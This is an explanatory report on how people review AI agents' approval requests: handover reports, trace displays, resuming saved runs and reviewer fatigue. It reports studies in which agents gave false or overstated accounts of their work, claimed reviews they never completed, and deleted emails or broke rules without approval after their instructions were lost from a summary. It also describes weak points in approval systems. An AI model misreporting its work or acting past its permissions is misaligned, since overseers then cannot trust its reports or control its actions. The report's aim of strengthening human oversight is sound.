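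Xu's experiment does not show whether this information helps people. The success rate rose from 76% to 84% with the second agent watching, but handovers cannot explain the 44 additional successes, because only three of the 517 runs ended in a handover and one of those succeeded. The runs also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond on average, too short for anyone to read a summary.

### What a handover report should contain

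These sources suggest eight items for a handover report. The test of assumption lists, which the next section covers, is the only evidence in the table that comes from people reviewing an AI agent.

| Item | What it covers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal and limits** | What the user asked for and what they ruled out | Indirect evidence: cues help people resume interrupted tasks |
| **Present state** | Where the task stands now | Indirect evidence: the I-PASS programme included it, and Bishop and colleagues estimate that it saves searching |
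| **Changes already made** | What the agent has altered, and whether anyone can undo it | Mostly argument: I-PASS includes the patient's treatment so far |
| **Proposed action and its effects** | What will happen if the reviewer approves or refuses | Indirect evidence for listing actions and contingency plans, as part of I-PASS; argument for the rest |
| **Assumptions** | What the agent has taken for granted | Argument, and the test in the next section |
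| **What the agent sought and did not find** | Which questions are still open | Argument |
| **Source of each claim** | Whether it comes from the user, the log or the agent's own inference | Partial evidence: reconciling sources reduced misinformation with a small model, but readers never saw the source labels |
| **Time limit** | How long the decision can wait, and what happens if nobody answers | Argument |

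There are good reasons to include even the items that rest on argument. For example, if a report does not mention backups, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found one, found none or never looked. Even "no backup found" is ambiguous, because the agent may have searched everywhere or may have failed to open the place where the backup was. The report should therefore also list where the agent searched and what it could not open.

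Assumptions are harder to list, since an agent can report only those it has identified. The list will sometimes leave out the most dangerous one, so a reviewer should not treat it as complete.

The reviewer needs to know how much time they have, because they may rush if they wrongly believe the run is about to expire. They also need to know what happens if they don't respond, which should never be automatic approval when the action is irreversible.

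I-PASS also has the receiver restate the main points. An approval prompt could include a similar step, and a later section covers whether this helps reviewers find errors.

### A handover report for the disk-space case

With the facts of the disk-space case and a few more invented details, a full handover report might look like this:

> The agent needs you to decide whether it may permanently delete the folder "Archive" (410 GB). The main risk is that the folder may contain the tax records that the user wants to keep, as the agent has not looked inside the files. The user's instruction at 9:00 was "Free up space on this disk, but keep the tax records." The user did not say how much space they need or where the tax records are. The disk has 6 GB free out of 2,000 GB (disk check, step 139), and the agent has paused after 140 steps. It has cleared 6 GB of temporary files, which programs will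 recreate when they need them, and has changed nothing in "Archive" (command log, steps 22 to 41). The deletion will free 410 GB, but the command bypasses the recycle bin, so the files will be gone for good unless another copy exists (proposed command and folder size, step 138). The agent is assuming that nobody needs the folder, because the file dates suggest that nobody has opened its files since 2023 (step 97). It found no second copy on the external drive, but it could not sign in to the online backup, so a copy may exist there (search results, steps 121 to 126). If you refuse, the agent will leave the folder alone and look for other files to remove. It can also search the folder for tax records first, which should take about ten minutes. There is no time limit, and the agent will not delete the folder unless you approve.

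This takes a minute or two to read, while the full trace takes more than twenty. The decision and the main risk come first, as severity does in I-PASS. Most reviewers would probably ask the agent to search the folder before they decide. An agent that had to fill in these fields might even notice that it should search the folder before asking anyone.

A colleague who did not set the task can also use the report. It shows that the user never told the agent where the records are, so the colleague knows what to ask.

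A small edit that anyone can reverse does not need a report this long. The proposed change and a sentence about its purpose may be enough. The full version is for actions like this deletion, where a mistake is permanent and requests are rare enough for people to read them.

The report may still contain errors. If the agent searched the wrong drive and reported that it had searched the right one, the entry would look just as convincing as a correct one. With the source labels, a reviewer who doubts the entry can go straight to the six steps of the backup search without reading the other 134.

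## How should a long record of actions be shown?

If a handover report doesn't mention an error, it can't direct the reviewer to the right steps of the trace. The reviewer then has to find the error in the trace, and the way the interface displays it affects how hard that is. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this with Magentic-UI, the research prototype that works in a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The best display seemed to save reviewers some time, but it did not help them catch more wrong answers.

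### Reading the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had the full trace, could watch the browser live, and could change the plan or take over. The researchers then checked whether the person and the agent together had reached a correct result. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart:** 1 of 9 attempts ended wrong.
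- **Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site:** 5 of 10 ended wrong.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium:** 10 of 12 ended wrong.

In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price six times and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

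Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, screenshots and plans were long, repetitive or hard to make sense of. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed odd. This can catch an absurd total, but it can miss one based on an estimated ticket price, because that total looks believable. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

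These failure rates reflect the agent's mistakes as well as the reviewers', and no group used a different display. The rates show that people miss errors even when they have a full trace, but they don't show how many more errors people would have caught with a better display.

Most steps in a trace aren't needed to check the answer. For *HANSEL*, two researchers went through 96 runs of web agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the result. On average, they marked 3 of 12 steps. The rest were mostly page loading, failed clicks and abandoned searches. At that rate, about 35 of the 140 steps in the disk-space case would matter, but the reviewer would not know which ones.

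### Three shorter displays

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand:

- **A flowchart** shows the agent's main actions as boxes in order. Clicking a box opens the matching screenshot.
- **Cited text** is a short paragraph that gives the answer, the reasons for it and an outline of the process. Underlined phrases open screenshots.
- **A list of requirements and assumptions** covers what must be true for the answer to be correct, and what the agent took for granted. One requirement might be that a search for train tickets is set to Friday. One assumption might be that a family buying a museum membership does not want guest passes.

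Participants judged whether the agent's answers in finished runs were correct. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks. Participants always had access to the full trace as well.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right judgements when the agent was wrong** | 39% | 52% | 65% |
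| **Right judgements when the agent was correct** | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| **Average time per task** | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the list may have been easier to spot. The times include thinking aloud.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

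A reasonable process can still go wrong in a single step. A flowchart box labelled "sort by price" looks the same whether the agent sorted the results or clicked the wrong menu. In the disk-space case, the chart might show the agent listing large folders, checking when someone last opened them, searching for a backup and proposing a deletion, as a careful person might. It would look the same if the agent had been unable to sign in to the online backup.

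A summary of the steps hides mistakes in how the agent carried them out, but restoring every detail makes the trace too long to read.

The list of requirements also caused problems because it did not follow the agent's process. Some participants could not connect it to what the agent had done, and one described the context as "very torn apart". Participants went back to the original trace eight times when using the list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. Reading more of the record may help explain both why the list took longest and some of its advantage in accuracy.

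People seem to know they need the detail even though they dislike reading it. Participants ranked the full trace last on average when asked which display they preferred. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the full trace first, slightly ahead of the list.

### Assumptions and missing information

The aquarium task shows why a list of actions is not enough. The user gave the number of adults, the children's ages and the number of visits, but did not say whether the family lived in Washington State, which affected the price. The agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then. Prices also changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price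 or weekend prices.

An agent's assumptions can be hard to see in a trace of its actions, because an assumption is often something the agent did not do. On the aquarium's website, visitors had to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent left it empty, in effect treating the family as non-residents. For a similar question about a children's museum, where one page listed all the prices, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. The page layout seems to have determined which assumption the agent made, and no single step in the trace looked wrong.

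A list of assumptions lets the reviewer check such choices together at the end instead of being interrupted for each one. Six participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. But no study has tested assumptions separately from requirements, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

One participant ranked the list first because it showed what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The participant thought the other two displays made the answer seem more certain than was justified. For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. In the disk-space case, "keep the tax records" would be marked unknown, because the agent never looked inside the files.

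An empty display can be informative too. In one run examined for *HANSEL*, a user asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, and the agent answered from general knowledge. *HANSEL* shows the web pages an answer relied on, so here it would show none. The answer might still be right, but the reviewer would see at once that the agent had not checked it.

It is harder to show whether a search was thorough. A participant in the third study said they could check specific facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

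### A list linked to the full trace

The third study combined the list with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted part of a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the trace and the linked list. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a web browser and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

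Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For example, when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the list and 3.64 without it. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the spread of about 1.35 gives roughly 0.88, which the correction lowers to about 0.85. The 95% interval gives a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

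| | Trace only | Trace with linked list | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right judgements, all tasks** | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| **Time taken when they found an error** | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| **Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7)** | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants made 37 right judgements out of 48 with the list and 35 with only the trace. The published averages also imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so in this sample they caught no more errors with the list. The two additional right judgements were on correct answers, which participants using only the trace had sometimes rejected. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit, so a bigger study could find either.

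Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the list, but the interval for that difference includes zero. The interval for the difference in participants' confidence only just excludes zero, and that result is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the formula treats all the judgements as independent, although each participant could account for two of those 11.

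The green ticks in the list may explain the higher confidence. The list put a tick beside every requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even when the trace was wrong, and an unsure reviewer may have taken a row of ticks as confirmation. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

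These studies cannot establish how often reviewers in general miss errors or which display is best, because the participants were twelve people from one company, all used to agents. The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights themselves. A real product would have to generate them automatically and might do worse, because it would sometimes leave out the assumption that mattered. But many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. The studies are more useful for showing how reviewers go wrong, and different people appealed to a "reasonable" process on different tasks.

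### Other displays that people have tested

*HANSEL* uses a language model to pick out the pages that the agent's answer relied on. The software then opens them as live web pages, restores the agent's filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant passages. The reviewer can correct a wrong setting directly on the page, such as the wrong city in an apartment search.

Fourteen people did four tasks with *HANSEL* and another four with an ordinary display that had source links and a step-by-step trace. They had to submit the right answer, whether or not the agent had found it. Successful tasks took an average of 130 seconds with *HANSEL* and 168 with the ordinary display. People gave the right answer in 82% of tasks with *HANSEL* and 75% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, the figures were 68% and 61%. Average confidence rose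 from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

As with the linked list, reviewers were faster and more confident but not clearly more accurate. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, because the ratings cover all the tasks, including those that participants got right. But some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected. The language model also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary, and a reviewer who looks only at the selected pages cannot catch an error on a page the model left out.

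Some displays help people find a particular fact. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that separates a run into an activity feed, a timeline, files and a log of commands. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had produced. With this interface they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

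Answering a set question is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned, and these participants also had hints about where to look. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes an even smaller test, in which five people searched coding runs for patterns such as a command repeated at least 20 times. A graph makes such patterns easy to see, but a reviewer usually does not know what to search for.

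Other designs are meant to show which choices mattered. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who give agents long research tasks, and all of them had trouble recovering what the agent had decided and why. The Atlas interface draws a run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the agent's reasons, and links each direction to the papers and experiments that came from it.

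Suh and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies why a prompting technique works on some tests but not others. Overnight, it narrows six model families to two and adopts a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. The researcher could ask the agent about the scoring rule the next morning, but would first have to suspect that it mattered. A tree could bring the choice to their attention.

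Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat workspace. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. But these are self-ratings, and the other studies suggest people can feel better informed without catching more errors.

### How far the agent's own account matches the record

All these displays depend at least partly on what the agent wrote about its work. During the pizza task, one participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

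A trace mixes records made by software, such as commands and screenshots, with the agent's own descriptions. Even a careful reviewer can be misled if both look equally reliable.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measures how much coding agents' final reports leave out, using 5,851 real sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat. Agents took a median of 59 actions per session, and their reports made a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the session's actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log, even though it only had to name broad types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

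A report has to omit some actions, because one that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Reviewers cannot treat a report that leaves out a lot as a warning sign, because reports covered only about 1.6 percentage points less of the work in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

The same paper tests whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. It compares the order of action types in the plan, the log and the report:

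**repair index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log**

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, but reports all three planned steps. All three reported steps fit the plan but only two fit the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. In the real sessions the median index was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan more closely than the log. But the index tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). So a report may match the log least when the reviewer most needs to know that the plan changed.

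This measure is crude because it covers only six types of action and most reports make few claims. A log that lacks a common type of action will fit both the plan and the report poorly, which could produce part of the correlation. The index does not show whether any particular claim is false.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked individual claims in 435 reports from SWE-chat against the records that came before each report. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Some errors were minor, such as describing a "Load more" button as infinite scrolling. Others could lead to a bad decision. In one session, an agent reported that its fix was running properly on the live system, but the successful check was of an older version.

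Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after making real edits and passing real tests. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so other kinds may be more common than it suggests. Sorting out a disputed report took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). These times exclude the user's reading and thinking between messages.

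Agents sometimes overstate how much they checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as deciding whether payment software was ready for release. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent finished by falsely claiming to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files.

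Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not finished missed 77%, but they told the user that more checking was needed. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, and they warn that the rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

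They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful whether or not the work is complete. They did not test this, but note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025 for false claims by its o3 model.

Another model could check the report before a person reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. The same model, given only a simple request to look for such claims, found 60%. But automated checkers can accept too many claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a model accepted 67% of a sample of claims as supported by the logs, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. Neither study tested whether a checker's warnings help reviewers.

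An interface can also show the evidence for a claim beside it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* recommends linking each claimed result to the action that verified it and marking results that have no such action. It describes a report that included the claim "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run. This kind of display would make the missing test run obvious. For the pizza order, the interface could have shown the browser's cart next to the sentence about three items, so the reviewer only had to count.

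## Can the agent continue from where it stopped?

An agent that stops for approval can usually wait hours or days for the answer and then continue. It resumes from a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state saved when it stopped, but files and prices may have changed while the reviewer was deciding. Some systems also repeat work when they resume, or lose the reviewer's answer.

### From the request to the answer

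OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how approvals work in the Agents SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. Applied to the disk-space case, the process has five steps:

1. The agent proposes to delete the archive folder. The software that runs the agent checks whether deletions need approval, and holds the command because they do.
2. The software saves the state of the run in a file or database. The program can then shut down.
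3. The request reaches the reviewer, for example in a chat window or an email.
4. The reviewer answers, and the software records the answer with the saved state.
5. The software loads the state and continues the same run. It either carries out the deletion or tells the agent that the reviewer refused.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, similarly recommends storing everything the reviewer needs before sending the notification, and logging who decided what and when.

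To continue, the agent needs information from before it stopped, including the conversation with the user's instructions, the plan, the results of earlier steps such as the failed backup search, and any permissions the reviewer has already granted or refused. The checkpoint must also contain the exact command. If it recorded only that the agent was waiting to delete old files, the model would have to write the command again after approval, and the new command might differ from the one the reviewer read.

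A checkpoint can record facts about the outside world, but those facts can change afterward. For example, it may record that a folder held 410 GB at noon, and a colleague may add files at two o'clock. Going back to an earlier checkpoint also does not restore deleted files or unsend an email.

### Three systems compared

LangChain documents LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Apache Airflow schedules data-processing jobs, and its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a review step for jobs an agent carries out. The details for the Agents SDK come from OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide.

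| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Airflow's agent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State kept** | Whatever state the developer has defined for the run | Approvals, tool inputs, the application's own data and the state of any nested agents | The original prompt, every version of the output and all feedback |
| **What the reviewer can do** | Approve, refuse or edit, depending on what the developer builds | Approve or refuse each action, once or for the rest of the run | Approve, reject, or request changes with a comment |
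| **If nobody answers** | The run waits indefinitely | The run stays saved, and the developer has to add any time limit | The task fails once the time limit passes, if the developer has set one |

LangGraph and the Agents SDK can pause an action before it runs. Airflow's agent review covers finished work, so the agent may already have deleted the folder by the time a person reviews the work.

Airflow also lists waiting reviews on a general page of required actions. Reviewers can approve from that page, but the agent's output appears only in a separate chat window, so anyone who approves without opening the chat has not seen the work.

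An approval in the Agents SDK normally covers a single action. If the reviewer instead approves a tool for the rest of the run, that permission is saved with the run's state and still applies after the run resumes. A reviewer who did this when the agent first asked to delete temporary files would never see the request about the archive. AWS advises limiting such standing permissions to a specific command or resource, and either excluding riskier actions or asking the reviewer to reconfirm them regularly.

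### The files change before the answer arrives

Suppose the reviewer looks through the archive at one o'clock and finds no tax records. At two, a colleague saves last year's tax papers there. At four, the reviewer approves the deletion. The approval is genuine, but the reviewer based it on what the folder contained at one.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced this failure in an approval system for coding agents called DSH. One session asked to write to a file and waited for approval. A second session got its own approval and changed the same file. When the first session's approval came through, DSH checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission was still valid. It did not check whether the file had changed, so the first session overwrote the newer version.

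This happened in a single live run, which shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. In a separate controlled test, Zhang and colleagues tied each approval to the version of the file the reviewer had approved, and the software then blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a broader version of this remedy, in which an approval lapses if the target, the proposed value or the surrounding state changes. The change may come from another action. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), one purchase is awaiting review when a second goes through and uses up the team's remaining budget. The software therefore has to check the budget again when the reviewer answers, and refuse the first purchase even if the reviewer approved it.

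These checks take time and produce more requests. Reading all 410 GB to compute a fingerprint of the archive would take about 45 minutes on a disk that reads 150 MB a second. Comparing file names, sizes and dates would be much faster, but would miss some changes. Either way, a harmless new file would cancel the approval, and the reviewer would get another request.

The software also checks only what someone thought to include. If the reviewer approved the action because the online backup held a copy of the archive, and someone then cancelled the backup, a check of the archive alone would find no change.

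### A step runs twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, it restarts the block of code that contained the question, so everything before the question runs again. Suppose the block emails colleagues that the archive is about to be deleted, and then asks for approval. The colleagues get a second email when the reviewer answers, even if the answer is no. If the block instead moved the oldest 50 GB of files to an external drive before asking, the second run would move the next 50 GB.

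If an action could cause trouble by running twice, LangChain recommends putting it after the question or in a separate block, or writing it so that repeating it has no further effect. The developer has to find every such action.

A crash can cause the same problem. If the program stops just after sending the deletion command, it may restart with no record of whether the command worked. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) notes that a timeout can also leave the outcome unknown.

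In *Beyond Approved Actions*, each approval works only once, and the software marks it as used before the action starts so that a retry cannot reuse it. But if the crash comes after that and before the software has deleted anything, the approval is used up and the folder is still there. Someone then has to check the disk and ask the reviewer again, which is reasonable for an irreversible action but a nuisance for a small one.

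### Nobody answers in time

Airflow also has a more general approval step, separate from its agent review. Apache Airflow's source code lets the developer choose a default answer that takes effect when the time limit passes, and the default can be "Approve". If the disk-space request went out at noon on Friday with that default and a 24-hour limit, the agent could delete the folder on Saturday without anyone having looked at the request. If the developer sets a time limit but no default, the step fails when time runs out.

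Automatic approval suits only work that people can correct later, such as an internal draft. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from Temporal, which makes software for long-running programs, cancels the action if the reviewer refuses or does not answer in time. OpenAI's guide advises blocking the action in cybersecurity work if the review times out. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe option, usually blocking the action.

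Blocking is also risky because the disk has only 6 GB free and may fill up over the weekend, which could stop other programs from working. A second reviewer can prevent that, but is more likely to face a cold restart. LangGraph waits indefinitely unless the developer adds a limit. This protects the folder, but AWS considers it a mistake to have no plan for unavailable reviewers, because the work can stall indefinitely.

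### A refusal without a reason

If the reviewer refuses without giving a reason, the agent knows only that it may not run this command. It still needs to free space, so it may try another way. It could delete the archive's subfolders one at a time, or compress the files and remove the originals. The reviewer would see a new request only if the new action also needed approval. It is unclear how often agents do this.

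Current software makes it easy to refuse an action without giving a reason. LangChain's *RejectDecision*, which defines the format of a refusal, makes the message optional. According to the JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the agent receives a standard text if nobody writes a message.

A useful refusal describes what the reviewer wants to protect. For example, "Do not remove anything from Archive until I have checked it for tax records" rules out other ways of removing the files as well as the original command. Writing this takes longer than pressing a button, and the reviewer has to know why the action should be refused. The Agents SDK also lets a reviewer refuse every further use of a tool during the run. That would protect the archive from the deletion tool, but it would also stop the agent from using the tool on files that nobody needs.

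### The run starts again from the beginning

Suppose a reviewer spends an hour checking the archive and asks the agent to keep three subfolders. If the run then restarts from scratch, the agent may propose a different list, and the reviewer cannot tell which parts of the earlier check still apply.

How Airflow resumes depends on how the review ended. In recent versions, its durable mode records each request for changes with a fingerprint of the output the reviewer read. If the task then fails for a technical reason, the retry repeats the recorded steps, applies the feedback and continues from the first unanswered question. If a repeated step produces a different output, Airflow asks the reviewer again from that point and drops the later feedback. This takes more of the reviewer's time, but it prevents a comment on one version from silently changing another.

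After an outright rejection, a retry discards the feedback and asks the model for a new first output. Without the durable mode, the retry also runs every tool again. Requesting changes instead lets the agent build on the reviewer's work, but only for a limited number of rounds. By default, the reviewer must approve or reject the fifth version.

If the reviewer takes a long time to answer, the developer may have changed the agent's instructions or tools in the meantime, and the saved state may no longer load. OpenAI advises developers to store a version number with the state, and its JavaScript guide recommends keeping the old and new versions of the toolkit installed side by side. OpenAI also warns developers not to put passwords or other secrets in the saved data unless they intend to keep them there.

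### When the agent's history is shortened

An agent can lose context even if nobody restarts it. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, the software usually has the model write a summary and continue from that, a process called compaction. A checkpoint saved afterwards contains the summary, so even a perfect restore won't recover what the summary left out.

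This can undo a refusal in the disk-space case. The reviewer tells the agent to leave the archive alone, and the agent moves on to other files. An hour later, a summary describes the goal as freeing space and lists the archive as the largest folder left, but omits the reviewer's instruction, so the agent may propose deleting the archive again.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing without approval before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

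Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, showed more directly that agents break rules when compaction drops them from the summary. Seven models always followed rules such as "do not email anyone outside the company" while they could see them, but broke them in 30% of cases after compaction. One model never broke the rule in a long, unshortened conversation, which suggests that length alone was not the problem. It broke it 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from the summary, and never when Chen restored it. Models most often broke rules specific to one organisation, because they tend to avoid plainly dangerous actions even without a rule. They could easily break a rule like "keep the tax records", since deleting an old folder is not suspicious in itself.

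Studies differ widely on how often summaries lose instructions. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations. The methods they tested, mostly with smaller open models, kept 17% of the instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. The second figure is probably closer to ordinary use, but losses varied greatly by kind of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. A reviewer's correction is often one of the last two kinds.

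The losses also accumulate. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, despite explicit instructions to keep the user's constraints in the summary. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule rarely returns once it drops out. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries.

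None of these experiments tested corrections that a reviewer gave in an approval prompt. Wang and colleagues found that most methods kept an instruction more often if it came shortly before compaction, so a recent correction may survive the first summary but could still be lost in a later one.

Removing old tool results while leaving the conversation alone might avoid the problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which this method solved as many programming tasks as summaries did, at a lower cost, and infers that the loss comes from rewriting the history, not from shortening it. The evidence for this is weak because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in that experiment kept the original task description, so its rules could not disappear. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that kept the last five turns and rewrote nothing, and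 it lost nearly all the inserted instructions. Whether instructions survive probably depends on whether the user's own messages are kept.

It seems to work better to keep the user's instructions in a separate list and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model compile the list, which kept over 90% of the instructions. Chen copied the rule back word for word, which took about 47 tokens (pieces of words) and reduced violations to zero. The list has to be updated when the user withdraws an instruction, or that instruction will be added back too.

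An agent may not follow an instruction even when it is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the email agent still deleted messages in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary may have contributed, since in at least one session it had changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam.

For an irreversible action, it is safer to enforce a correction through a permission that the model cannot override. The deletion tool could block all deletions in the archive, whatever the summary contains. That would also block harmless deletions there, and someone has to remember to lift the restriction. This approach works only for instructions that software can apply, such as protecting a named folder. To protect "the tax records", someone would first have to find out where they are.

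## Why do people begin to approve without looking?

A saved run and a clear handover report help only if the reviewer reads them before answering. Many people read less as the requests keep coming, often for sensible reasons. Reading takes time, most requests are harmless, and a reviewer who lacks context needs longer for each one.

### When a check is worth the time

A check pays for the reviewer when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the time it takes:

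**chance the action is wrong × chance the check catches it × loss if it goes ahead > time the check takes**

Suppose 2% of the actions an agent asks about are wrong, a check catches 60% of those, and each wrong action that goes ahead takes the reviewer 500 minutes to repair. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 minutes of repair. A reviewer who has to rebuild the context from scratch might need 12 minutes for the check, twice the time it saves. With a good handover report, the check might take two minutes, a third of the time it saves.

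The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how missing context affects both whether people check and how well they check. With these error and catch rates, a 12-minute check saves time on average only if a mistake would waste more than 1,000 minutes. For a two-minute check, the threshold is about 167 minutes.

The formula assumes that the reviewer knows these numbers, which nobody does. It also gives both checks the same 60% chance of success, although a good report would probably raise that chance and a misleading one would lower it. And it treats every loss as repair time, but nobody can replace lost tax records by working longer. A reviewer may also reasonably spend more time checking than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of disaster.

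Averages can also mislead. Suppose 99 of 100 requests could do only negligible harm, while the other could waste 50,000 minutes, or about five months of work. The average is still 500 minutes. Checking all 100 from a cold restart takes 1,200 minutes and averts 600, while checking only the dangerous one takes 12 minutes and averts the same 600. A reviewer who can't tell which request is dangerous has to spend more time checking than the checks save, or rely on luck. Even a one-line note that a deletion is permanent could therefore save a lot of time.

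### When someone else bears the loss

If the reviewer bears only a tenth of the loss, they lose 50 minutes to a mistake instead of 500, and a check averts 0.6 minutes of their own expected loss. Even the two-minute check now takes them more time than it saves them, although it still averts six minutes of expected loss in total. In the disk-space case, a colleague who handles the approval may lose nothing if the user's tax records disappear.

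Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations reward careful review, drop productivity targets that discourage it, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. Choosing an independent reviewer reduces the incentive to approve, but doesn't necessarily add one to check. Such a reviewer is also more likely to start without context and need the 12 minutes.

However, people don't weigh only their own losses. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a wider survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 30.8% said they were more careful with requests at work than on personal projects, even though an employer usually bears much of the loss at work. Professional pride or fear of blame may explain this. Deadlines make people less careful, though. One interviewee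 with three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test.

### How one skipped check leads to the next

Skipping a check usually has no visible consequences, because the action was probably fine anyway. The reviewer may conclude that the agent is reliable, even though some errors have gone unnoticed. They also know less about the task than if they had checked, so the next check takes longer. Both effects make it more tempting to skip that check too.

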